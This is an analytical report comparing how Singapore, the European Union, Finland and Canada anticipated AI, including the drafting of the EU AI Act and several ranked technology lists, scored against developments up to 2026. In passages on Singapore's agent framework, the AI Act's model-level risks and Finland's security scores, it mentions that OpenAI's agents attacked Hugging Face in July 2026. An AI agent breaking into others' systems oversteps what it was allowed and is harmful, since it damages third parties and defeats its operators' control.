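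Access to AI chips became a practical problem for Singapore in January 2025, when the United States announced limits on exporting them to most countries, including Singapore. The US withdrew the rule in May, before the limits took effect. Singapore also depends on foreign companies for AI models. Its national programme, AI Singapore, trained the first versions of SEA-LION, a language model for Southeast Asian languages, from scratch, but has built later versions on open models from Google, Meta and the Chinese company Alibaba.

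The first four tests give these results:

| Publication | Noticed AI | Technical route | Timing | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Future Deck* and *Foresight 2014* | Yes, as automation | Machine learning, by 2014 | Far too early on cars | Right on professional work, wrong on programming |
| Cards for 2035 | Yes | Specialised systems such as Watson | No dates for AI | Good on AI companions |
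| Driving forces for 2040 | Yes | Growth in computing power, but no language models | No dates for AI | Good on energy, weak on jobs |

### What reached a decision

*Thinking About Tomorrow*, the Centre for Strategic Futures' handbook, claims that futures projects feed into long-term plans and policy reviews. For AI, the evidence for this is much stronger in some cases than in others.

Singapore's foresight record is best on driverless vehicles. The transport ministry's futures unit, set up in 2013, was the secretariat of the national committee on autonomous road transport and was responsible for "driving policy and strategy formulation", according to *Conversations for the Future*, so the people who studied the technology also helped write the policy. Parliament changed the law in 2017 to allow trials on public roads, and in 2025 the transport authority chose two local companies to run driverless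 shuttles in Punggol district, with technology from the Chinese firms WeRide and Pony.ai.

The documents show that scanning led to a study of automation, but not that the study changed policy. The study followed a vote prompted by the scan, and the centre said it would produce "concrete policy recommendations" on education, training and regulation. It may not have prompted SkillsFuture, a national programme of adult training that the government launched at about the same time, because a separate review of polytechnics and technical colleges had called for similar changes in 2014, while the study was still under way. The manpower ministry turned its work on future jobs into a game in which officials played workers and employers, and the centre reports that players came away convinced of the need for lifelong learning. This is evidence that officials paid attention to the issue, but not that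 budgets changed.

The timing of events suggests that the Centre for Strategic Futures may have influenced Singapore's approach to AI governance. The centre began a series of discussions on AI ethics and governance in 2016, and the tenth-anniversary issue of its *Foresight* reports that it held a workshop on AI and risk with two research centres at the University of Cambridge in 2018. In January 2019 Singapore's data protection commission published a model framework for the responsible use of AI, one of the first from any government. The officials involved may well have attended the centre's discussions, but they also had an advisory council that included Google, Microsoft and Alibaba, and governments everywhere were discussing the subject after AlphaGo's victory in 2016.

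The centre's influence on the national AI strategies is even harder to trace. The first strategy, published in November 2019, set out five projects: freight planning, municipal services, chronic disease, education and border clearance. Each was a separate use of machine learning, similar to how AI appeared on the centre's cards. The second, published in December 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release, included a plan to raise the number of AI specialists to 15,000. The centre had asked about home-grown talent seven years earlier, but anyone who had tried to hire a programmer in Singapore would have asked the same question. The office behind the first strategy was also part of the Prime Minister's Office, which made contact easy but doesn't show who persuaded whom.

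Singapore designated an AI safety institute in 2024. In January 2026 its media and technology regulator published a voluntary framework for AI agents, which advises companies to limit what an agent can access and to keep people accountable for what it does. In February the prime minister, Lawrence Wong, announced a National AI Council that he would chair. The framework came six months before the attack on Hugging Face and addressed the relevant danger, but no public document connects the framework to the centre's scanning.

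### Readiness or prediction

Singapore's practitioners would object to much of this scoring. The foreword to the Centre for Strategic Futures' *Foresight 2015* (2015) begins "One can never predict the future", and the cards for 2035 carry a note that they are not predictions. The exercises are meant to make officials question their assumptions, so that they react faster when something unexpected happens. More than a thousand officials have played a game based on the 2035 scenarios, in which they bargain for money and opportunities as citizens of three different Singapores.

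Singapore's own history gives its planners reason to distrust confident forecasts. In the 1960s the government feared that the population would grow from 1.8 million to an unmanageable five million by 2000, and in 1972 it began its "Stop at Two" campaign. Ho recalls in the anniversary issue of *Foresight* that within three years the birth rate fell from 23.1 to 17.7 per thousand, below the target of 18. Incomes and women's education were also rising, which would have lowered births anyway. Ho concludes that governments must be willing to change course.

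The handbook bases the argument on the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where people know or can measure the probabilities, and uncertainty, where they cannot. The Centre for Strategic Futures argues that planners often mistake uncertainty for risk. Its rule is that prediction works when patterns hold and foresight helps when they break.

By that rule, the centre should have made more predictions about AI. The growth in computing power that it reported in 2021 was a pattern that continued, though more slowly. METR's time horizons have also followed a fairly steady curve since 2019. An analyst could have used such trends to tell ministers that models would probably become much more capable within five years, and to put a probability on it, though not to predict ChatGPT's release date. Much about AI's effects on society was uncertain in Knight's sense, but the direction and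 rough speed of technical progress were less so.

Readiness can also be tested. If the exercises work, ministries with futures teams should respond sooner or better than those without them. Singapore as a whole responded quickly to ChatGPT and to AI agents, which counts in the system's favour. But it is a rich city-state with a capable civil service and one party in power since 1959, so it might have moved as fast without any scenarios.

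### Judging a system that is mostly out of sight

Other governments study Singapore's system, as the invitation to Ho in 2013 shows. Its organisation best justifies its reputation. The system has lasted, trains more than a hundred officials a year, has senior readers and has changed its methods when they proved too slow. For example, the centre dropped its 18-month scanning exercise because it could miss fast-moving issues between rounds.

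Its accuracy is much harder to establish. The centre analysed the issues of 2012 in a formal report for ministries, but the report contained classified information, so the public has only the cards, which were conversation starters. In its 2017 book the centre praises its colleagues' foresight, saying that a 2010 study had "presciently" noticed the rise of freelance work and that scenarios from the same year had anticipated tension between locals and foreigners. It also admits to slow procedures, but it does not count how many of the issues from 2009 and 2012 came to nothing.

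Such selection can have a large effect. Suppose a unit circulates 100 issues and 20 of them prove important. If it later publicises 15 of the successes and 5 of the failures, readers will see a success rate of 75% when the true rate is 20%. Nothing suggests that the centre does this deliberately. People remember their good calls and aren't asked to write articles about the others. One exception is the foreword to *Foresight 2014*, where Peter Ong, then head of the civil service, recalls that trade officials worried around 2005 about oil running short, but shale gas made energy look cheap and plentiful a few years later.

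Secrecy may also hide successes. The centre may have warned ministers about language models in 2021 in an unpublished paper. Singapore is a small country that trades with both the United States and China, so it also has good reasons to keep frank discussion of either one private. But outsiders can't verify a reputation for foresight that rests on unpublished work.

The government could settle much of this without publishing anything sensitive. It could give an independent auditor every issue the centre has circulated, with the date and the agencies' ratings, and publish only how many issues became important, how many did not, and which major developments were missing from the lists. The 50 issues from 2009 would be a good place to start, since few of them can still be secret.

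## The European Union's foresight and the first draft of the AI Act

The European Union publishes most of its foresight, whereas Singapore keeps much of its own private. The EU has also passed a law on AI, so readers can compare its forecasts with the text its officials drafted. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The draft had no rules for general-purpose AI models, although OpenAI had been offering developers access to GPT-3 for ten months.

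### Ambient intelligence in 2010

In 1999 a group of advisers from industry and research gave the Commission a vision called ambient intelligence. Computers would disappear into walls, clothes and cars, recognise the people around them and respond to speech and gestures. Researchers at the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, tried to work out what this would take, with the help of 35 experts. Their report, *Scenarios for Ambient Intelligence in 2010* (Ducatel, Bogdanowicz and colleagues, 2001), describes four scenes from ordinary life.

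In one scene Dimitrios, a 32-year-old employee of a food company, is having coffee with his boss. He carries a "Digital Me", or D-Me, in his clothes or perhaps in his body, and it learns about him as he goes about his life. It answers his calls in several languages, imitating his voice and accent. When his wife calls, it talks to her in his voice and tries to postpone the conversation.

Meanwhile, an elderly man in a nearby metro station has left home without his medicine and asks his D-Me for help. Dimitrios takes the same drug, so his device sends the man's device a list of pharmacies and alternative drugs, without revealing who Dimitrios is. Dimitrios's device then reclassifies his wife's call as urgent and alerts him. Their nine-year-old son has homework about daily life in Egypt. Ten minutes later the boy is on a live-translated video call with an Egyptian girl.

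| What the D-Me does | When people could do it | Technology |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the nearest pharmacy | By 2010 | Smartphones, satellite positioning and web search |
| Takes spoken requests | 2011, with Apple's Siri | Speech recognition trained on recordings |
| Translates a video call live | December 2014, on Skype, at first for English and Spanish | Deep networks for speech, and translation learned from examples |
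| Answers calls in its owner's voice | 2024, in the phone app Truecaller | Voice cloning with neural networks |
| Judges what is worth an interruption | 2024, for iPhone notifications | Language models |
| Uses its owner's medical history to help a stranger | Not in common use by December 2026 | None established |

Only the first function was routine by 2010. Ducatel and colleagues knew the date was ambitious, and wrote in an annex that the speech recognition Dimitrios depends on was "not expected by 2010". They also said the scenarios were not predictions. The year is best read as a target for researchers, and as a target it was about 14 years too early for the most striking function, a machine that answers the phone as its owner.

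The experts were vague about how machines would become intelligent. They expected software agents to negotiate with one another and hoped for better methods of "fuzzy matching", but did not foresee that one model could learn many skills from a huge collection of text. They did correctly identify the "key issue" as moving from narrow databases, each built for one domain, to systems that could work across domains "to very general levels". Twenty years later, the drafters of the AI Act left out this kind of generality.

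The experts were better at predicting consequences. In the scenario, Dimitrios's wife hates the D-Me and suspects him of living parallel lives, and he has lost some of his stored data in a crash at his provider. The experts wanted an off-switch within everyone's reach, and they worried about privacy, false identities and criminal uses. The scenario doesn't make clear whether his wife knows she is talking to a machine. The AI Act now requires companies to design such systems so that people know this.

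The scenarios were also connected to research spending. ERCIM's *Special Theme*, from a network of European computing institutes, reports that the Commission had already put ambient intelligence into its research plans for 2000 and 2001 and made it a key concept in the programme that followed. That programme had about €3.6 billion for information technology. The scenarios therefore developed and helped promote an idea the Commission had already adopted. According to CORDIS's *Scenarios for the future set to stimulate interest in FP6*, a British advice service used parts of the report, including Dimitrios's story, to interest organisations in applying for the money.

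The research did not produce the intelligence. *AmI Innovation Narrative*, a later history of the idea, cites a 2010 review by José and colleagues that found few lasting principles for researchers to build on and many teams still creating systems from scratch to make the scenarios work. Vivid stories can have this effect when a funding agency adopts them, because a team can reproduce a scene in a laboratory without solving the general problem behind it.

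The experts had also counted mobile communications and portable devices among Europe's strengths. They expected people to stop carrying phones and use public screens instead. Apple launched the iPhone in 2007, and in 2013 Nokia, then Europe's leading phone maker, agreed to sell its phone business to Microsoft.

### A list of 100 breakthroughs

The Commission's research department took a more systematic approach in *100 Radical Innovation Breakthroughs for the future* (Warnke, Cuhls and colleagues, 2019). The team came from institutes in Germany, Romania and Finland and adapted a Finnish method. Software searched recent scientific and technical publications for possible innovations, and people sorted, merged and discarded the results over several rounds. *RIBRI*, the project page of the German institute Fraunhofer ISI, describes this as the first use of such a semi-automated search at EU level.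 The final list has 87 technologies and 13 social practices, such as basic income and car-free cities.

The team scored each technology from 1 to 5 on its likelihood of significant use by 2038, its maturity, and Europe's position. The likelihood scores came from an online survey of experts and a panel of PhD students, whom the team thanks for answering "under severe time pressure". The maturity scores were based mainly on patents and publications, and the scores for Europe's position also drew on the experts' opinions.

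| Technology | Likelihood of significant use by 2038 | Europe's position | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Neuromorphic chips, modelled on the brain | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Chatbots | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Driverless vehicles | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Computational creativity | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Harvesting methane hydrate, a frozen gas | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Artificial intelligence | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Flying cars | 3 | 3 | 2 |

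The likelihood scores hardly distinguish between the technologies, because 77 of the 87 got a 4 or a 5. Artificial intelligence came 32nd, below bioluminescence and methane hydrate, a fuel that nobody yet produces commercially. This is partly because the team gave speech recognition, chatbots and computational creativity their own entries, so the entry called "Artificial Intelligence" covered only new designs for neural networks.

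#### Chatbots

The team noticed that chatbots were moving from fixed scripts to machine learning. It reported that millions of people in China and Japan used Microsoft's Xiaoice and Rinna, some of them for emotional company. Most of its examples were more modest, such as an Australian bank's program that had learned 13,000 ways of asking more than 200 common questions about business accounts and could answer them. The team expected chatbots to assist customer service staff rather than replace them, and wrote that a general-purpose chatbot on par with humans was "not expected in the foreseeable future".

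The team finished the manuscript in May 2019, three and a half years before ChatGPT. It is debatable whether the first ChatGPT was on a par with humans, but it was certainly general-purpose, and an official who had read the entry would not have been watching for it. The forecast of wide use by 2038 was correct but far too cautious.

The top score for Europe's position was a worse mistake. The team advised the EU to exploit its strength in chatbots, citing a Scandinavian telephone company and three Nordic banks as examples. By 2026 the strongest models came from American companies and the best open ones from China. Patents and publications had measured Europe's part in an earlier kind of chatbot. Building the new kind took enormous computing power and investors willing to pay for it, and none of the three scores covered either. In 2001 a European exercise had likewise found Europe strong in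 mobile phones, another field that was about to change.

#### Creativity and neural networks

The entry on computational creativity was bold for its time. The team wrote that computers could already produce work almost indistinguishable from human work, and expected them to help designers find new ideas. Image generators and language models have since made both common.

The AI entry shows that the team was following research closely, but that this helped little. It describes generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes fake images and another tries to detect them, and capsule networks, a new design meant to recognise an object from any angle. The team expected an "explosion" of computer-generated text, pictures and video, and warned that fake media would become a much bigger problem. Both predictions came true, but capsule networks had little impact, and other methods overtook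 adversarial networks for making images. The entry does not mention the transformer, which was already nearly two years old.

It does discuss the attempt to build systems that learn a new task from one or a few examples, the ability that later made general-purpose models useful. The team called this an open problem and expected progress from networks with an added working memory. A year later, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reported the ability in OpenAI's GPT-3, which used a different design, the transformer.

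The Commission published the list on 13 June 2019. Science|Business' *Commission foresight group spots 100 radical innovation breakthroughs with strong impact* (2019) reported the advice to invest more in AI and related technologies. Warnke and colleagues also called for public discussion and "ethical reflection", especially on technologies that could affect many parts of society, including AI and emotion recognition. They did not say what a law on AI should cover.

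The Joint Research Centre (JRC) identified 256 weak signals in the scientific literature through its own text-mining project. Such software is good at finding terms that are becoming more common, but officials cannot use it to determine which few of the 256 developments will matter most outside the laboratory.

### Global trends and annual reports

The EU's institutions also produce joint foresight reports through the European Strategy and Policy Analysis System (ESPAS). In its 2015 report, ESPAS expected new technologies to transform societies. Its next major report, *Global Trends to 2030* (2019), separated "mega-trends", which are almost impossible to change within a decade, from "catalysts", which move faster and are less certain. The distinction is helpful for population or climate. AI moves fast enough to belong with the catalysts, but an official planning for it would still need to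 know how fast and in what direction it was moving. ESPAS described foresight as "much more about shaping the future than predicting it", so it did not see supplying dates as its main job.

The Commission began publishing its own annual foresight reports in September 2020. The first was about resilience after the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The second, in September 2021, was about Europe's freedom to act without depending on others. One of its ten areas for action was strengthening the EU's capacity in data management, AI and other advanced technologies. The third, in June 2022, considered how digital technology could help or hinder climate policy. All three reports presented AI mainly as something Europe should have more of, or as a tool for reaching another goal.

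ChatGPT did not change this at once. The annual report of July 2023 was about sustainability and wellbeing, although the European Parliament had already voted for rules on the models behind ChatGPT. ESPAS published its next major report in April 2024, after Parliament had passed the AI Act. In June 2025 the Joint Research Centre published a long study of generative AI that covered agents, which companies were already selling.

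Commission President Ursula von der Leyen has given the clearest account of what the institutions expected. In a speech in May 2025, she said that when the EU negotiated its 2021–2027 budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050". She now expected this in 2026. She named no source for either date. The budget talks took place between 2018 and 2020, while the Commission was preparing the AI Act. If officials didn't expect AI to approach human reasoning until around 2050, they had little reason to write rules for systems that could.

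### How the proposal sorted AI systems

The Commission published its proposal on 21 April 2021. Officials sorted AI systems by their intended purpose, the use the provider specifies in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The provider is the company that puts the system on the market.

The draft would ban a few uses of AI, such as social scoring by public authorities. Its high-risk category included safety parts in products that EU law already covered, such as medical devices, and uses in eight listed areas, among them education, employment, policing and border control. Providers of high-risk systems would have to check the training data, document how the systems worked, test their accuracy and make sure people could oversee them. Chatbots and deepfakes would mostly need only a notice that they were artificial. The draft imposed no new duties on other systems.

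A program that ranks job applicants and one that recommends films may use the same kind of machine learning. Under the draft, only the first would be high-risk, which makes sense because a bad ranking can keep someone from getting a job, a much greater harm than a bad film recommendation.

A general-purpose model does not fit this scheme, because its developer has no single purpose in mind. The same model can rank applicants, recommend films, mark essays and write software. Under the proposal, OpenAI could have offered GPT-3 without any of the duties for high-risk systems as long as it did not market the model for a listed use. A small company that built a recruitment tool on GPT-3 would have become the provider, responsible for training data it had never seen and could not change.

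Some risks also come from the model itself, whatever product contains it. A bias or security flaw in a widely used model can appear in thousands of products. A model that is good enough at programming can break into computers even if nobody sells it for that purpose, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

### What the drafters could have known

The evidence was public by April 2021. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 was almost a year old, and in March 2021 the company announced that more than 300 applications were using the model, which was producing 4.5 billion words a day. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper on the risks of large language models, appeared the same month. It was already famous because a dispute over a draft had ended with one of its writers, Timnit Gebru, leaving Google in December 2020.

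The drafters recognized part of the problem. In a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede an EU law's articles, they wrote that suppliers of "pre-trained models" and other components should cooperate with the companies that used them. They saw such models as parts of a product, like software tools or data. But the articles imposed no duties on developers who sold only the model.

None of the EU's foresight reports had described this legal gap. The closest were the 2001 remark about systems that work across domains and the 2019 list, with its section on learning from a few examples. To find the problem in the draft by building on these, an official would have had to imagine one model serving hundreds of companies and then ask which of them would be responsible for it. Scenario writers could have done this, since Ducatel and colleagues had described in similar detail who would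 bill Maria, a business traveller in another of their scenes, for her hotel, car and data.

There is also little sign that the drafters used the foresight work. The Commission's memorandum on the proposal credits an expert group of 52 people, an online forum with about 4,000 members and a public consultation that drew 1,215 responses, but no foresight exercise. In 2019 the expert group had divided AI into narrow and general systems and stated that all systems then in use were narrow. The US National Intelligence Council made much the same division in April 2021, although GPT-3 did not fit either category.

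The Commission's organisation may have contributed. Its department for digital policy, DG CONNECT, drafted the AI Act. In the list of 100 breakthroughs, Warnke and colleagues thank officials from the departments for research, industry, agriculture, justice and several others for attending their workshops, but none is listed as being from DG CONNECT. In 2001 DG CONNECT, under an earlier name, had helped run the project on ambient intelligence. On 29 April 2021, eight days after it proposed the AI Act, the Commission announced that it would build foresight into how it prepares laws.

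### How the Council and Parliament added rules

An EU law of this kind needs the agreement of the Council, which represents the governments of the member states, and of the European Parliament. In August 2021 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, urged the EU to cover general-purpose systems, which the draft did not address. The same month, researchers at Stanford University published a long report on what they called foundation models.

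Slovenia, which was chairing the Council, responded in November 2021 with a new article confirming that a general-purpose system would not fall under the law merely because someone put it on the market. The Council had noticed the problem but left the developers of these systems out for the moment. France, which chaired the Council next, proposed the opposite in 2022. The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, six days after the release of ChatGPT. It would require general-purpose systems that could serve high-risk purposes to meet some of the high-risk requirements, which the Commission would adapt later. A provider could avoid this by ruling out every high-risk use in its instructions.

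ChatGPT had more influence on Parliament, which voted on its position in June 2023. Members wanted every developer of a foundation model to reduce foreseeable risks, examine its data and register the model. Developers of models that generate text or images would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material they had used. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy objected to binding rules for foundation models and proposed codes of conduct instead. France and Germany each had a promising developer to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha.

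The negotiators reached a deal in December 2023 after three days of talks, and the law entered into force on 1 August 2024. It kept the draft's sorting of AI systems by purpose and added a separate chapter for general-purpose models. Developers of all such models must document them, give information to companies that build on them, follow copyright law and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open models. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

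The law presumes systemic risk if the computer operations used in training add up to more than 10²⁵. OpenAI needed about 3 × 10²³ operations for GPT-3:

10²⁵ ÷ (3 × 10²³) ≈ 33

GPT-3 therefore falls well below the threshold for the stricter duties, but it would count as a general-purpose model. Training computation is a rough measure of danger, since developers keep getting more ability from the same number of operations. But regulators can apply it before anyone knows how people will use the model, unlike a test based on intended purpose.

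### Was the omission reasonable?

The drafters had good reasons to regulate AI by its purpose. The EU had regulated products that way for decades, and the AI systems that had demonstrably hurt people by 2021 had narrow purposes. In January 2021 the Dutch government resigned after its tax authority had falsely accused thousands of parents of benefit fraud, partly with the help of a system that scored them for risk. GPT-3, by contrast, was unreliable, and developers had to join a waiting list to use it. The Commission would have deserved criticism if it had put speculation about language models ahead of protecting benefit claimants.

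Early rules might also have covered the wrong technologies. If officials had based a chapter on advanced AI on the 2019 list, they might have regulated adversarial networks and capsule networks. By waiting until 2023, legislators could see what the models were and how companies used them. The proposal was also only a first draft. Slovenia addressed the gap within seven months, and the final law covered the models before most of its duties applied.

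This defence excuses the absence of detailed rules better than the absence of any rules. OpenAI had announced a month earlier that it was supplying a model to hundreds of other companies, so the drafters didn't need a forecast to know this was happening. They could have added a short article requiring model developers to share test results and information about their data with companies building high-risk products. It would have applied to any kind of model and given the Council and Parliament something to improve. Instead, they settled the main questions after ChatGPT had become a commercial success, while national governments were defending their own developers.

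The omission was therefore reasonable given which harms were most urgent, but the drafters misjudged how the industry was changing. The EU's foresight teams share responsibility for that misjudgement. They had repeatedly told officials that AI would be important, which officials already believed, but had not examined how a law that regulated AI by purpose would work if one system could serve nearly every purpose.

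### The amendment of 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. Those for most high-risk systems were due a year later, but the European standards bodies were late with the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law.

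The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The amendment also banned apps for making fake nudes, starting in December 2026. Because the ban is defined by purpose, it fits easily into the 2021 scheme.

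Industry groups had asked for more time, and the missing standards gave them a fair argument. But people who apply for jobs or loans will wait 16 months longer for protection against the kind of system the Commission understood best in 2021. Companies that sell software for ranking job applicants now have until December 2027 to comply. Developers of general-purpose models, whom the first draft left out, have had duties since August 2025.

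## Ranked lists of future technologies and disruptions in Finland and Canada

The European Commission's list of 100 breakthroughs, on which AI came 32nd, adapted a method that Finland's Parliament had commissioned. In 2018 the Finns published a new list and put neural networks first. In Canada a government foresight unit ranked disruptions instead of technologies, and in 2024 it placed AI sixth out of 35. A ranking has to put some things below others, so readers can check later whether the priorities were right.

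### Finland's first list, 2013

The Finnish Parliament has a permanent Committee for the Future, made up of MPs, which describes anticipating technology as one of its key duties (Parliament of Finland's Committee for the Future, 2016). One member, Ville Vähämäki, wanted a tool that would rank new technologies by how promising they were. He complained that most existing lists mixed technologies at different stages of development, and that some served their authors' interests.

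*100 opportunities for Finland and the world* (Linturi, Kuusi and Ahlqvist, 2015), the English edition of the 2013 report, describes the tool the three researchers built. About 600 people joined a Facebook group, and about 100 of them suggested online sources on technical breakthroughs. The researchers chose 100 technologies and defined 20 "global value-producing networks", areas of life such as passenger transport, healthcare and learning. They then met with a committee adviser and scored how much each technology could matter in each area, using the values 0, 1, 3, 5, 10 and 20. A score of 5 meant more than €100 million of added value for Finland or a large effect on everyday life, and a score of 20 meant that the expected change in that area could not happen without the technology.

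The final score multiplied this potential by how ready the technology was:

promise = (sum of the 20 impact scores) × (2 × maturity + science + development + know-how + access)

Maturity scores ranged from 1, for something a scientific paper suggested was possible, to 4, for a product in a growing market. Scientific interest could add at most 2 points, commercial development 1, Finnish know-how 1, and Finnish companies' access to customers 3. The researchers left out the two Finnish factors to produce a separate global ranking.

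The researchers admitted that they had chosen the weights intuitively. Maturity counted double, so a product already on sale got 8 points for maturity and a laboratory idea only 2. They noted that this favoured technologies people had already noticed.

None of the 100 entries had AI or neural networks in its name. These came closest:

| 2013 entry | Global rank | Finnish rank |
|---|---|---|
| Open data and big data | 2 | 1 |
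| Self-driving car | 10 | 7 |
| Pattern recognition and search | 25 | 27 |
| Speech recognition and translation | 29 | 34 |
| Recognising people | 32 | 31 |
| Recognising and managing emotions in robots | 36 | 42 |
| Predictive analytics | 66 | 67 |

Linturi and colleagues mentioned machine learning as one of many methods for analysing big data. They did not score it separately, although it was already the best way to recognise speech and images. An official could have read the list as seven separate opportunities, several of them less promising than augmented-reality glasses (4th in the world) or gamification (6th), the use of game features in other activities.

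The top global entry, "extremely dense processors", deserved its place because developers needed much more computing power to train large neural networks. But the researchers justified the ranking by the many products that would use denser chips, and did not single out AI.

### What changed in the 2018 edition

The Facebook group grew to as many as 2,600 people for the second edition. Linturi, Höyssä and colleagues (2022) explain in *Radical Technology Inquirer* that a small group "has a limited view" and rarely finds the unexpected. The researchers selected 1,600 articles that 213 members, nearly all Finns, had suggested. Risto Linturi and Osmo Kuusi then assigned the 2,000 impact scores themselves, and 88 experts reviewed the results in 12 workshops.

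They also simplified the formula:

total value = (sum of the 20 impact scores) × maturity

Maturity now ran from 1 to 7, and the Finnish terms were gone. For each area of life, the researchers described the dominant way of doing things and a challenger. In passenger transport, for example, the challenger to private cars was a service of driverless vehicles. A technology could get 10 or 20 points only if it helped the challenger succeed. The researchers also split big data into several entries because they thought the greatest untapped potential had moved from collecting data to processing it.

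Neural networks now had their own entry, and it won easily:

| 2018 entry | Rank | Sum of impacts | Maturity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks and deep learning | 1 | 191 | 5 | 955 |
| Autonomous cars and trucks | 2 | 134 | 5 | 670 |
| Scanning the environment and positioning | 3 | 93 | 7 | 651 |
| AI performing local work on a global basis | 4 | 159 | 4 | 636 |
| Speech recognition, synthesis and interpreting | 8 | 93 | 6 | 558 |

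Adding scores across 20 areas favours a technology that is useful almost everywhere. Before the maturity multiplier, cloud computing scored 57 points without getting 20 in any area, while a cure for dementia scored 44 despite getting 20 in healthcare. Linturi and colleagues designed the method with the internet of 1993 in mind, when it was immature and essential to nothing but could be of some use to nearly everyone.

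Giving technologies credit for being useful in many fields was the best idea in the Finnish method, because breadth of use distinguishes general-purpose AI from earlier software. The European team's likelihood scores did not take AI's breadth into account.

### Neural networks, from score to outcome

Linturi and Kuusi gave neural networks 20 points in four areas, 10 in seven, 5 in seven and 3 in two:

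(4 × 20) + (7 × 10) + (7 × 5) + (2 × 3) = 191

191 × 5 = 955

Neural networks were given a maturity of 5, which meant that well-funded companies were competing to finish a version for production. That was too low for 2018, because Google had been using neural networks in its translation service since 2016. A maturity of 7 would have raised their total to 1,337. They ranked first anyway, and would have done so even with a maturity of 4, but a 3 would have dropped them to seventh.

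Four areas scored 20 points: acquiring information, the automation of work, work and income, and power structures. Acquiring information was an excellent choice. The criteria required a technology to affect the everyday life of at least one person in ten every week, or to be worth more than €200 a year per person. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly ChatGPT users in October 2025, many of whom used it to look things up.

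The researchers scored AI's importance for work correctly but tied the scores to a doubtful picture of the future. They imagined that decentralised robots would take over tasks, and that cooperation, self-sufficiency and tiny businesses would displace salaried jobs. In 2026 most AI at work is software that runs in large data centres, and most of its users are still employees.

They were less accurate about power. The challenger they described was a system in which people made decisions together by subject, wherever they lived. So far AI has done more to concentrate power, since a few companies in the United States and China control the strongest models. A score of 20 indicates that a technology will matter to power, but a government also needs to know who will gain from it.

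Neural networks got only 5 points in safety and security, while driverless vehicles got 20. The low score for neural networks looks like the weakest judgement in the entry, given that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

The timing is hard to judge because the researchers looked ahead to 2037 and gave no year for individual technologies. They acknowledged that the method could not identify which technical solution would succeed, so an entry for neural networks covered the transformer and every failed alternative to it. A minister who trusted the list in 2018 would have paid close attention to the right field but would not have known that fluent language models were about four years away.

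### How the Finns checked and updated their work

In 2016 Finland's Parliament commissioned a follow-up to the first list. Linturi and colleagues report that, despite some clear misses, the top 25 technologies had matured fastest on average, followed by the next 25, and so on down the list. They suggest that technologies with uses in many sectors attract steadier investment. The result is encouraging, but Linturi helped make the original forecasts and led the follow-up. The ranking formula also gave extra weight to technologies that already had funding and customers, which were likely to advance anyway.

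The researchers were less successful in judging which parts of society would change first. They compared the 2013 and 2018 scores and found the fastest progress towards the challenger in passenger transport. Education came 19th out of 20, partly, they thought, because its institutions were so entrenched. By 2026 students were using AI routinely, while most people travelled much as they had in 2018. Schools were slow to change, as the researchers expected, but students could use ChatGPT without waiting for their schools to adopt it.

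Linturi and colleagues ranked neural networks first but underestimated what they could do in foresight itself. In 2022 they rejected suggestions to use AI for the scoring because they thought it would be weak at understanding social needs, let alone imagining new ways to meet them. Four years later, Björkroth, Linturi and colleagues (2026) used generative AI to produce a new edition, *Societal transformations 2026*, partly to find out how much of the work AI could support. The team designed the appendices, which fill more than 2,000 pages, mainly for AI systems to read, and Linturi built a customised version of ChatGPT to answer questions about them.

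### Canada's scans of 2012 and 2013

In its 2012 study *MetaScan*, Policy Horizons Canada, the federal government's foresight centre, named AI among the digital technologies that would shape the world, along with sensors, data analytics, robots, 3D printing and virtual telepresence. For *MetaScan 3* (2014), the centre consulted more than 90 experts and looked 10 to 15 years ahead, and it also covered biotechnology, nanotechnology and neuroscience.

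They warned of possible jobless growth, in which new technologies would raise productivity while employers needed fewer people. Nearly the opposite happened over the following decade. About three million more people were working in Canada in 2025 than in 2013, partly because of immigration, and productivity grew so slowly that a senior official at the central bank called it an emergency in 2024. The forecast period runs to 2028, so AI could still cause jobless growth before it ends.

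Canada was unusually well placed to spot early that AI would advance through neural networks. The winners of the 2012 ImageNet competition worked in Toronto, and CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation with federal funding, had supported neural network research since 2004. But grouping AI with other digital technologies gave ministers little reason to connect this research with the future of work.

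### The 35 disruptions of 2024

Analysts at Policy Horizons Canada drew up a list of 35 possible disruptions for *Disruptions on the Horizon* (2024), using published research, interviews and workshops. They then surveyed about 500 officials, foresight experts and other contacts, who rated each disruption's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and said when it could occur. The table gives each disruption's overall rank, which combines likelihood and impact, and its expected date in years from 2024.

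| Disruption | Overall | Likelihood | Impact | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People cannot tell what is true and what is not | 1 | 1 | 8 | 2027 |
| Biodiversity is lost and ecosystems collapse | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2031 |
| Cyberattacks disable critical infrastructure | 4 | 9 | 7 | 2028 |
| Artificial intelligence runs wild | 6 | 10 | Outside top 10 | 2030 |
| World war breaks out | Outside top 10 | Outside top 10 | 1 | Not in top-10 timeline |

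By "runs wild", Policy Horizons meant that AI develops quickly, its use becomes pervasive, society cannot keep up, and people do not widely understand where it is in use. This is milder than AI escaping human control. Most of it had happened by December 2026, about four years before the average date. Companies were selling agents that could work for hours, and the European Union had postponed its main rules for high-risk AI. A critic could reply that society was already failing to keep up in 2024, and the definition includes no measure that would settle the argument.

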